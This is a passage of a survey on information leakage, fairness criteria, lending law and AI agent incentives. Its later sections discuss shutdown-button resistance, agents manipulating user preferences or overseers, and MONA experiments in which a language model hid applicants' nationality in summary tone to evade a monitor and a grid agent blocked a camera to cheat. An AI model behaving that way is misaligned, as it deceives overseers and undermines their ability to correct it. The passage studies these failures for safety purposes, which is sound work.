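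The guessing measure can miss a large influence when the secret is easy to guess from the start. Suppose 98% of applicants belong to one group, and a lender approves 90% of that group and nobody from the other. Whatever the decision, the observer's best guess is that the applicant belongs to the majority. That guess is right 98% of the time with or without the decision, so the measured leakage is 0. Teuber and Beckert therefore calculate the chance of a correct guess as if the groups were equally large. They convert it into a score called fairness spread, which in this example is 0.9, the difference between the approval rates.

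### Charging an agent for what it reveals

Leakage can also be a cost in an agent's objective. In Cundy and Ermon (2020), *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize

expected total reward − Σ λₜ · I(aₜ; uₜ),

where aₜ is its action at step t, uₜ is the sensitive part of the situation at that step, and λₜ is the price of a unit of leakage. (Penalties on how far an agent departs from a trusted policy have a similar form but a different purpose.) The mutual information depends on the agent's own behavior, so it changes as the agent learns. When it is too hard to calculate directly, a second network learns to predict the secret from the action, and its success serves as the estimate.

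In one of their experiments, an assistant connects its owner to websites over ten steps. The owner has one of four internet addresses, and there are four servers, one of which is fastest for each address. The assistant can also use a step to buy a VPN, which makes all four servers work reasonably well from then on.

Without a penalty, the assistant always picks the fastest server, and its choice fully reveals the address, leaking about 2 bits. With the penalty, it buys the VPN at once and then uses the same server whatever the address is, because it no longer needs that information. The leakage falls to about 0.007 bits, and the assistant still gets the highest reward possible while keeping the address private. Acting at random would also hide the address, but would earn less reward.

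Cundy and Ermon also tried an existing differentially private learning method on a version of this task. At its highest noise setting, it earned a reward of 7.5 instead of 8.1 and still leaked about 0.16 bits. But that method protects the rewards the agent learned from, not the owner's current address, so the comparison mainly shows that differential privacy has to be applied to the information one wants to protect.

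In another experiment, an agent pushes a particle toward a central point while trying to hide one of the particle's coordinates. The second network assumed that the coordinate followed a bell curve and estimated that the leakage fell to zero. The researchers measured again without that assumption and found that leakage rose late in each run. Training responds only to the estimate, so it does not penalize leakage that the estimator misses.

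The penalty also measures each action separately, so an agent could get around it with Hobson's coin-flipping trick, by showing the flips in one action and the XORed secret in the next. Cundy and Ermon offer a stricter penalty that covers the whole sequence of actions and everything non-sensitive that happened along the way. This prevents the trick, but it also penalizes the agent for links between the secret and its surroundings that an observer of the actions alone might never see.

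### One budget for privacy and fairness

If an agent makes only one decision, requiring zero mutual information between the decision and a protected attribute is the same as requiring demographic parity, meaning that every group gets each outcome at the same rate. Researchers can therefore use the same mathematics for privacy and for fairness. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, do this for models that keep learning. Let W be the trained model and Sⁿ the protected attributes of the n people in its training data. The requirement is

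I(W; Sⁿ) ≤ εₙ,

and a privacy rule has the same form with a private variable in place of Sⁿ. Here εₙ is an amount of information, not the ε of differential privacy.

As with differential privacy, the budgets for successive updates add up. A thousand updates that each reveal at most 0.01 bits, given everything released before, reveal at most 10 bits in total. Developers who choose among saved versions of a model, or decide when to stop training, add nothing to this total if they rely only on releases they have already counted, but if they look at the data again to decide, they have to count that too.

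Zamani and colleagues use these budgets to bound how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. A limit on information about the private variable is not enough by itself, because the model can memorize any information in the task that is unrelated to that variable without using the budget. They acknowledge that their measure is an average, which may hide individual outputs with unusually large leakage, and they give a stricter version that applies to every output.

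For fairness, a budget on W has a more basic limitation, because it restricts what the model reveals about the people in the training data but doesn't restrict how the model treats new applicants. A lender could decide in advance to approve everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other. Because that rule doesn't depend on the training data, it reveals zero bits about anyone in it, yet it discriminates completely. Zamani and colleagues treat parity for new people as a separate problem. They show that if the model carries little information about the protected attributes and the other features together, the gap between groups in the training data will be close to the gap in the population.

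We still can't infer the cause of that gap from its size. A lender who marks down every applicant from one group can produce the same difference in approval rates as a lender who looks only at income, if the groups' incomes differ enough.

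## The view that only some routes of influence are forbidden in decisions about people

Most people would object to a lender who marks down everyone in one group, but far fewer would object to one who looks only at income. A rule that separates the two has to specify how a trait such as race, sex or age may and may not influence a decision. Researchers have proposed several such rules, and the same lender often passes one and fails another.

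### Six criteria for one loan rule

Teuber and Beckert compare programs that use an applicant's age group G and credit score U, which ranges from 1 to 10, to decide on loans. The flat rule approves everyone who scores at least 8. The age rule requires at least 8 from applicants near retirement and at least 6 from everyone else. A lender might defend the age rule by arguing that older borrowers have less time to repay before they retire, so they need to be able to afford larger payments. Teuber and Beckert don't claim that the age rule would be legal or right.

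Let D be the decision and let Y record whether the applicant would repay the loan.

| Criterion | What it forbids | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Not reading the attribute | Using age as an input | Any use of proxies for age |
| Demographic parity | Different approval rates at different ages | Using age, if the effects cancel out overall |
| Equalized odds | Different approval rates among people who would repay, or among people who would default | A gap in approvals that comes from a gap in repayment |
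| Equal predictive value | Different repayment rates among people who got the same decision | Different approval rates and different error rates |
| Counterfactual fairness | Any effect of age on the decision, including through things that age causes | Using age to cancel its own effects |
| Path-specific fairness | An effect of age along a route that people reject | An effect of age along a route that people accept |

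The flat rule meets the first criterion, but the age rule does not. Noninterference is slightly more lenient, because it lets a program read a trait as long as the trait never changes the answer.

Whether the flat rule satisfies demographic parity depends on who applies. It does if scores have the same distribution at every age, but not if older people tend to have higher scores, even though the program never receives anyone's age.

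Demographic parity means that the decision carries no information about the trait, I(G;D) = 0, so developers can train a model towards it by penalizing such information. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, minimize a weighted sum of the loss of useful information and the mutual information between the output and the trait. They leave conditional criteria such as equalized odds to future work.

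Equalized odds requires I(G;D | Y) = 0, so D may reveal only what Y already reveals about age. Equal predictive value requires I(G;Y | D) = 0, so once we know the decision, age tells us nothing more about repayment. Applicants who would repay have reason to care about equalized odds, since it gives them the same chance of a loan regardless of age. Someone who has to interpret the lender's decisions has more reason to care about equal predictive value, since it makes a rejection equally strong evidence of default at any age.

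Both criteria are hard to check, because nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Equalized odds also allows any influence that passes through Y. Suppose past discrimination has left one group with less savings and therefore more defaults. A lender who predicted defaults perfectly would satisfy equalized odds while rejecting many more people from that group.

### Why error rates and predictive value conflict

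A lender usually can't satisfy equalized odds and equal predictive value together. To see why, treat a rejection as a prediction that the applicant would default, and define four quantities for each group:

- p is the share of applicants who would default (the base rate).
- PPV is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.
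- FPR is the share of good borrowers whom the lender rejects.

The lender correctly rejects a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct rejection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the fraction of the group that the lender rejects by mistake, and dividing by the fraction of good borrowers, 1 − p, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, say PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, and each group has 100 applicants. If half of the first group would default, the lender rejects 40 would-be defaulters and 10 of the 50 good borrowers, a false positive rate of 20%. If 20% of the second group would default, the lender rejects 16 would-be defaulters and 4 of the 80 good borrowers, a rate of 5%, so good borrowers in the first group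 are four times as likely to be rejected.

The lender could cut the share of good borrowers it rejects in that group from 20% to 5% by changing either PPV or FNR. If PPV stayed at 0.8, the lender would have to approve 80% of the group's would-be defaulters instead of 20%. Keeping FNR at 0.2 would mean raising PPV to about 0.94, which requires more accurate predictions of default. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the lender never rejects a good borrower.

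Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in work on scores that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores in general, which holds unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The base rates are inputs to the formula. The result is the same whether a gap between them comes from discrimination elsewhere or from people's own choices, so the formula can't be used to decide which criterion the lender should give up.

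### Noninterference as a fairness rule

Teuber and Beckert treat the protected attribute, such as age, as the secret. Noninterference then means that two applicants with the same score always get the same answer, whatever their ages, so security tools can check a lender's code for discrimination.

If age and score are independent, noninterference implies demographic parity. The approval rate for an age group is the sum of P(U = u | G = g) over the scores u that lead to approval. Noninterference means the same scores lead to approval in every group, and independence means each score has the same probability in every group, so the approval rates are equal.

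The converse fails, as the XOR rule showed. In a more realistic example from the paper, a program approves only small loans for one gender and only large loans for the other. If the requested loan sizes are evenly spread and the cutoff is in the middle, both genders have the same approval rate.

Fairness spread, the score that Teuber and Beckert derive from an observer's chance of guessing the group, measures how far a program is from noninterference. At each score, take the approval chance of the most favored group minus that of the least favored, then average over the scores:

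S = Σ P(U = u) × (highest approval chance at u − lowest approval chance at u).

If scores are evenly distributed, the flat rule has a spread of 0. The age rule has a spread of 0.2, because age matters only for applicants who score 6 or 7. If 30% of applicants had those scores, its spread would be 0.3. A program that decided by age alone would have a spread of 1. An advantage at one score and a disadvantage at another can cancel out in a gap in approval rates, but not in the spread.

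In one of the paper's two case studies, the German wage tax program, the analysis found no influence of religion. A mistake would have been easy to make, because the government's specification is 26 pages of flowcharts and the code reuses the same variables across about 1,500 lines.

#### A failed guarantee for exceptions

A lender who wants to keep the age rule needs a way to declare its exceptions. Teuber and Beckert proposed restricted information flow for this. The lender sorts every combination of age and score into classes, and two applicants with the same score and class must get the same answer. For the age rule, one class contains older applicants who score 6 or 7, and the other contains everyone else.

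The paper originally claimed that this guarantees equal approval rates for every group within each class. A corrigendum withdraws the claim because Marco Favier found a counterexample. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and a second input that is true or false with equal probability. One class contains members of A with "true" and members of B with "false", and the program approves those with "true". The other class contains everyone else, and the program approves those with "false". The program therefore approves everyone in A and rejects everyone in B. The rule allows this because members of A and B with the same second input are never in the same class.

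The claim also fails for the age rule. Suppose scores are evenly spread. All the younger applicants are in the ordinary class, and the rule approves half of them. The older applicants in that class have one of the eight scores other than 6 and 7, three of which lead to approval, so their approval rate is 37.5%. The rates differ because taking the exceptional cases out of the older group changes its mix of scores.

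Even with exceptions, any two applicants in the ordinary class with the same score are guaranteed the same answer. The list of exceptions also gives an auditor something specific to dispute, but someone still has to judge whether the exceptions are justified, since a lender can write them broadly enough to permit complete discrimination.

### Following the causal routes

Advocates of causal criteria argue that whether a decision is discriminatory depends on the reason for it. An applicant who asks "would I have got the loan if I were younger?" is asking about a cause, which approval rates don't show. People also accept some causes and reject others. In the dispute over admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, many people thought a gender gap was acceptable to the extent that it came from men and women choosing to apply for different courses.

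Counterfactual fairness requires a model of what the trait causes. Teuber and Beckert invent one in which a credit score is the sum of an applicant's income and a value for their zip code, and older people live in zip codes with higher values. They join this model to the lending program, so that changing someone's age also changes their zip code and therefore their score. For a yes-or-no decision, the program is counterfactually fair exactly when the fairness spread of the model and program together is 0. With only two groups, the spread is the share of people who would have got a different decision in the other group.

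In this model, the flat rule approves 40% of older applicants and about 21% of younger ones. The age rule approves 40% of both, because its higher bar for older people offsets their better zip codes. Which rule has the lower spread depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Spread of the flat rule | Spread of the age rule |
|---|---|---|
| Age and score are independent | 0 | 0.20 |
| Age changes the zip code, with a new random value | 0.27 | 0.23 |
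| Age adds 2 to each person's existing zip code value | 0.19 | 0 |
| As in the second row, but influence through the zip code is acceptable | 0 | 0.19 |

Teuber and Beckert report the first, second and fourth rows. The fourth is a path-specific criterion, which keeps each applicant's zip code fixed while their age changes. A lender could defend this criterion if the home secures the loan, since the home's location affects its value.

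The third row follows from a small change to their model. In the original, an applicant's zip code at another age is drawn at random, independently of their actual zip code. If growing older instead adds 2 to the value a person already has, the age rule cancels the effect, because it requires 2 more points from older applicants. Both versions predict the same data, since each applicant has only one age when they apply, so a lender with perfect records on millions of people still could not tell whether the age rule's spread was 0.23 or 0.

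The paper's other case study is the invented car insurance model, in which gender and aggressiveness both affect engine power but only aggressiveness causes accidents. The insurer can't observe aggressiveness. If it sets premiums by engine power alone, the rule satisfies noninterference but fails counterfactual fairness. The spread is 0.36, meaning that 36% of drivers would get a different decision if their gender were different. If the program also reads gender, it can subtract what gender adds to engine power, which makes the result counterfactually fair. But this violates noninterference, since two drivers with identical cars may then pay different premiums because of their gender.

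#### What it means to change someone's race

A causal verdict also depends on which change we imagine. In the loan model, age has no effect on income, but someone ten years older would usually have worked ten more years. We get a definite answer from the model only because it leaves such effects out.

It is harder to say what changing an applicant's race would mean. We could change the box they tick, their name, how a loan officer perceives them, or their race from birth. Changing their race from birth might also change their parents' wealth, their school and the neighborhood they grew up in. Someone who differed in all these ways may not be the same applicant in any useful sense. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make the deeper objection that a social category such as sex is partly made up of the features that causal models treat as its effects. If so, there is no separate trait to change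 while the rest of the person stays the same.

This objection has less force against narrow questions, such as how a lender responds to the name on an application, because an experimenter can change the name without any theory of race. But changing the name won't reveal whether the lender relies on differences in wealth that past discrimination produced.

The broader criteria still help people state a disagreement precisely. Two people who disagree about the flat rule may find that they disagree about whether a lender may use zip codes. Teuber and Beckert warn that engineers could use a formal proof as a "seal" of fairness without understanding its assumptions, and recommend publishing those assumptions with the result. This is especially important for a causal model, because changing one assumption can reverse the verdict.

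### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A similar dispute arises in US law, which distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A lender who bases decisions on applicants' race engages in disparate treatment, even if approval rates are equal across groups. If the lender uses only a proxy for race, it may still be liable for disparate impact, even if it intended no harm.

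The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* explains. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applied a similar "effects test" to lending. A practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. This is close to a path-specific criterion, because whether a statistical gap is lawful depends on whether the route that produced it is acceptable.

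In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the credit act, removed the effects test, effective July 21. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the rule still covers neutral criteria that serve as proxies, but only if somebody designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that claims will now need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails.

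That standard suits cases where a manager picks a proxy on purpose, but it fits poorly when a machine learning model finds a proxy by itself, because there may be no intention to prove. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a legal commentary that welcomes the rule, predicts that lenders will use advanced models with more confidence. It also notes critics' concern that regulators will find it harder to detect unintended discrimination in those models.

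The change is part of a wider federal retreat from disparate-impact liability. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued opinions that the credit act does not authorize such liability and that the long-standing federal guidelines on it in employment are unconstitutional, according to de Kervor and Levine. The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

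Plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims against many lenders. The Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and that decision still governs mortgages and other loans secured on homes, even though the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulations. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, much now depends on the state. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

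Opponents have challenged both the federal and the state rules in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association, by contrast, asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

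This conflict arose in the insurance example because the insurer had to read gender to remove its effect. But the conflict isn't inevitable. A lender may be able to reduce a gap without reading anyone's race, by dropping a requirement that does little to predict repayment. Under the old federal test, lenders were expected to look for alternatives of this kind.

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and the racial equality directive, adopted in 2000, prohibits both. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

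In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's highest court barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums because of their sex on new contracts from December 2012. The counterfactually fair program in Teuber and Beckert's example would therefore be illegal. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, insurers may still set prices by engine size, even if men drive more powerful cars on average, as long as engine size is a risk factor in its own right. In the invented model, engine power is only a sign of aggressive driving, so it doesn't meet that condition.

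## The view that an agent should ignore some routes by which its actions pay off

Some researchers on AI agents take the idea behind path-specific fairness, which permits some routes into a decision and rules out others, and apply it to the routes from a decision to its reward. For example, a recommender can get clicks by showing people posts they already like, or by changing what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. On this view, the recommender may observe people's opinions, and its posts may change them, but it must not choose posts to get clicks from those changes.

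### Holding one variable fixed

Chris Olah proposed an early version of this rule, and Jessica Taylor helped formalize it. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Taylor describes an agent whose action A affects both a variable B, such as whether someone presses its shutdown button, and an outcome C with utility U(C). The agent should maximize U(C) while ignoring A's effect on C through B.

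Let d be the probabilities with which the agent actually chooses its actions, and let d′ be any alternative. The score of d′ is

v(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ drawn from d′, B caused by A, and C caused by A′ and B.

Changing d′ can change C directly but can't change B, which still follows from d. The rule accepts d only if no alternative scores higher. A solution is therefore a fixed point, a behavior that is a best response to the B it produces. A solution always exists if the agent may randomize.

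Taylor's example is a game with four actions. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and a score that favors shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
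| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximizer destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, let p be the fixed probability of a press. Shutting down scores 10p and making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p). If p is below one half, making 10 paperclips is best, but then people would always press the button and p would be 1. If p is above one half, shutting down is best, but then p would be 0. The only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. With p = 1/2, both actions score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5.

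So the agent leaves the button alone, but half the time it shuts down although nobody asked it to. Each of the two actions yields utility only in the case that action itself prevents, so the agent's actual utility is always 0, even though the rule scores its behavior at 5.

In a longer version, the agent has ten steps, and people press the button once there are 8 paperclips. If they do, the utility is the number of steps the agent spends shut down. Taylor's proposed solution is to stop after 7 paperclips half the time and after 8 the other half, which scores 5. Readers of the post noticed that this isn't a fixed point, because the agent can see the button. With p at one half, it would do better to make 8 paperclips and check the button, then shut down for the last 2 steps if it has been pressed or make 2 more paperclips if it hasn't. That scores (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The corrected solution is to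 shut down at once with probability 4/9, and otherwise to make paperclips until someone presses the button. It scores about 5.6, but its actual average utility is about 1.1.

The rule also makes the agent ignore early signs that someone will press the button. Suppose people press it exactly when a fair coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press, and a staple is worth 2 if they don't. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 2.5 on average. But the rule draws B again, independently of the coin, so the agent always makes a paperclip and earns 1.5 on average. This is a loss for safety because signs of an imminent shutdown are evidence that the agent is doing something wrong, and a good agent might respond by winding down carefully.

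### Indifference methods

Stuart Armstrong suggested a variant without the fixed point in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016). Given evidence e, the agent picks the action a that maximizes

Σ P(B = b | e) · E[U(C) | a, b, e],

summed over the values b. The probabilities of B come from a separate policy that the agent doesn't optimize. In the four-action game, if the separate policy is always to shut down, then p = 0 and the agent simply makes 10 paperclips.

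This agent can take the coin into account, but the separate policy may poorly predict the agent's own behavior. If people would never press the button under that policy, the agent has no reason to look at the button, although its real behavior may well make them press it. A commenter on the post also described how the agent could cheat. It could enter a lottery and arrange for someone to press the button if it loses. Given that nobody presses the button, the agent must have won, and its action can't change the weight on that case. Taylor's rule avoids this trick because it sets B by intervention, and forcing the button to stay unpressed doesn't make the agent win the lottery.

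*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) uses the example of a robot at a concert to develop several related techniques. The robot's first job is to give wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink. Later, its job is to serve people wearing them at the bar. If it gets rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks.

One remedy is to base the drinks reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs. Nothing the robot does at the door can change that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Another is to reward drinks only for a random 1% of customers, whose IDs a human checks. The human corrects any wrong wristband, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra ones.

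These remedies let designers control an agent whose full reward they don't understand. But if the reward depends on how an event would have turned out under the default policy, people can't use the actual event to control the agent. For example, if the event is a person's instruction, the agent follows the instruction the person would have given under that policy, whatever the person actually says.

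A third remedy corrects the robot's reward when it moves from the door to the bar, canceling any gain it expected from handing out extra wristbands. The robot can then serve anyone with a wristband, but has no incentive while at the door to hand out too many. However, an agent would not change its expected reward by deleting the correction, so its goal gives it no reason to keep the correction in place.

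For a shutdown button, such a balance has to be exact. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that care about outcomes but not about the button itself. Under some further assumptions about rational choice, such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to this problem greatly reduce performance, and that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs more support before anyone can say whether the solutions are worth that loss.

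### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of an agent's situation, with nodes for its decision, its utility and the other variables, and arrows for causal influence. Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive precisely. Let X(d) be the value that X would take under decision d. The agent has such an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some d,

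E[U with X replaced by X(d)] ≠ E[U].

In other words, it would matter to the agent whether its decision could act on X separately from everything else. They proved that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Such a path does not guarantee the incentive, but without one the incentive is absent whatever numerical values the model uses.

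The recommender's diagram contains the path posts → opinions → clicks. Everitt and colleagues remove it by rewarding the agent for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's real opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the agent's utility. The prediction must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time, which would leave much less data to learn from.

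The same diagrams apply to fairness. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. A predictor has a response incentive on an attribute if every optimal policy responds to it, so this predictor has one on race but not on gender. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the incentive on race but makes the predictions less accurate. With a shutdown button, however, designers want the agent to respond to the button without having an incentive to control it.

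### Path-specific objectives

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt generalized these ideas in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, since it may be wrong for a designer to rank them. The price of an asset can also be delicate, because deliberately moving it may be illegal market manipulation.

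If Z is the delicate state, an ordinary agent scores an action a by the total reward it expects, with Z responding to a. The path-specific objective instead uses

U(a, Z(ā)),

where Z(ā) is what the delicate state would have been under a default action ā. Everything else responds to a as usual. In the river problem, pushing the person aside and taking the short path is worth 10 to an ordinary agent and 0 under this objective, while the long path is worth 1 either way.

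A reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives the example of a recommender that suggests five posts in a row to users who leave as soon as they don't click on one. Users click on each cat post with probability 50%. They click on the first panda post with probability 40%, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on every later one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. If the agent has to calculate as if opinions never changed, its estimate for the panda posts is only about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

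Designers have to choose a default for Z. The most principled option is to simulate how Z would change under a trusted policy, but they can also use a rule for how Z normally changes or freeze Z at its current value. The default must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive comes back. Unlike under Taylor's rule, the agent doesn't have to search for a fixed point, because designers set the default separately from the policy the agent is learning.

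Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested all three options in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks recommended articles for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst ones. Users who clicked became more loyal to the site, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty by giving good service.

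Over 100 runs, all three options reduced the drift in users' preferences, and the trusted-policy version did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training time rose by less than 15%. Preferences still drifted, though. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

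### Side effects

The experiment shows why removing the incentive may not be enough. The delicate state must also be stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this with a website that makes users type a project's name before deleting it. This step prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete the project.

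They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But the posts that most interest someone with a given worldview might also radicalize them. A recommender that ignores its effect on beliefs would still show those posts, because they earn clicks directly. One harmful case is enough to show that a system is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader "impact incentive" that also covers side effects, so an agent can have one on beliefs without any instrumental reason to change them.

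### Estimating what would have happened

A path-specific objective is also hard to calculate. Suppose a recommendation keeps a user on the site longer, and the extra time affects both the user's opinions and the number of clicks. To ignore only the route through opinions, the agent has to combine the clicks from a long visit with the opinions from a short one. No experiment can give the same person both visits, so experiments can't determine these scores without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. In a simulator, designers can rerun the same case with the same random numbers, but for real users they need a model they can't fully test.

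Armstrong and Gorman show how such a model can go wrong. In their example, a mobile game matches each new player with a stronger opponent, who carries either a longsword or the Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom. The weapons are equally good, but the mace is flashier and more expensive. Players who lose to the mace come to overrate it and buy it. To stop this manipulation, the designers have the agent predict purchases as if players' rankings of the weapons had not changed.

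However, a player who loses to the mace also learns something about how to fight with one. The agent has to predict what players would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the weapons equally, and it has never seen such a player. A model that predicts purchases from rankings and a model that predicts them from fighting knowledge both fit all the data. With the second model, freezing the rankings doesn't change the predicted purchases, so the agent goes on matching players with the mace. If the expensive weapon is a sword instead, players learn the same skills from either opponent and the problem disappears.

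One of the incentive researchers replied for the group and agreed that an agent can still influence a variable even when it has no control incentive on it. The group had begun to say "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that the concept covers only influence that serves the agent's goal. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than that of ordinary side effects, because the agent can learn to act just as if it were trying to manipulate the player.

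Both points are correct. The theorem about diagrams assumes the agent uses the right causal model, and in Armstrong and Gorman's example the agent has learned a wrong one that fits the data equally well. The designers could treat fighting knowledge as delicate too. But each variable they add leaves the agent with fewer legitimate ways to respond to what players want, and they would have to think of every variable that can serve as a proxy for rankings.

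### Agents that ignore later rewards

Designers can avoid listing delicate variables by having the agent ignore every route through its own future rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do this in *MONA* for agents trained by trial and error. Ordinary training credits each action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the action seems for the future. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent then has a control incentive on the current step's state, reward and approval, but on no later state or reward.

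In one experiment, a language model handled loan applications in two stages. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct answer always matched nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to use the tone of its summaries as a proxy for nationality. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance. The monitor's scores were the same with both kinds of training, so the better outcome did not require better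 detection.

This finding depends on where the approval comes from. The hidden signals came back when a frozen model made a decision from each summary and the result of that decision served as the approval. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks useful without waiting to see how it turns out.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) looked at approval learned from examples. In this small grid game, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera first and then scoring twice. In the original results, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, they never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million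 originally, so the agent may have needed more training. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely finishes anything has little chance to cheat.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a mistake. They advised against using MONA on the systems of the time.

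The agent can also still gain by misleading the overseer. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even an agent with a benevolent goal can have a reason to manage the people who could override it, because it can make an override less likely without harming anyone. The graphical test can't distinguish honest influence on an overseer from manipulation, because both lie on a path from the agent's decision through the overseer to the agent's payoff. A path-specific objective could exclude manipulation and still allow honest influence, but someone would have to specify which ways of changing an overseer's mind are legitimate.

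Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, returns to the shutdown button with a method meant to avoid the loss of performance that concerns Thorstad. The agent gets the power to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. Its reward for an action is then

Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates,

where Q is the total reward it predicts under its original goal and δ is a small bonus. Because the first term always assumes a refusal, a detour to disable the button only wastes time. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing, so the agent heads straight for its target and shuts down if someone asks. Hudson proved that, under certain conditions, it does as well on the original goal as an unmodified agent until someone sends an update. But every other way of blocking updates has to cost the agent at least a little, because an action that blocked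 them for free would score just as well as one that didn't.

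## The view that a flow is right or wrong relative to its setting and task

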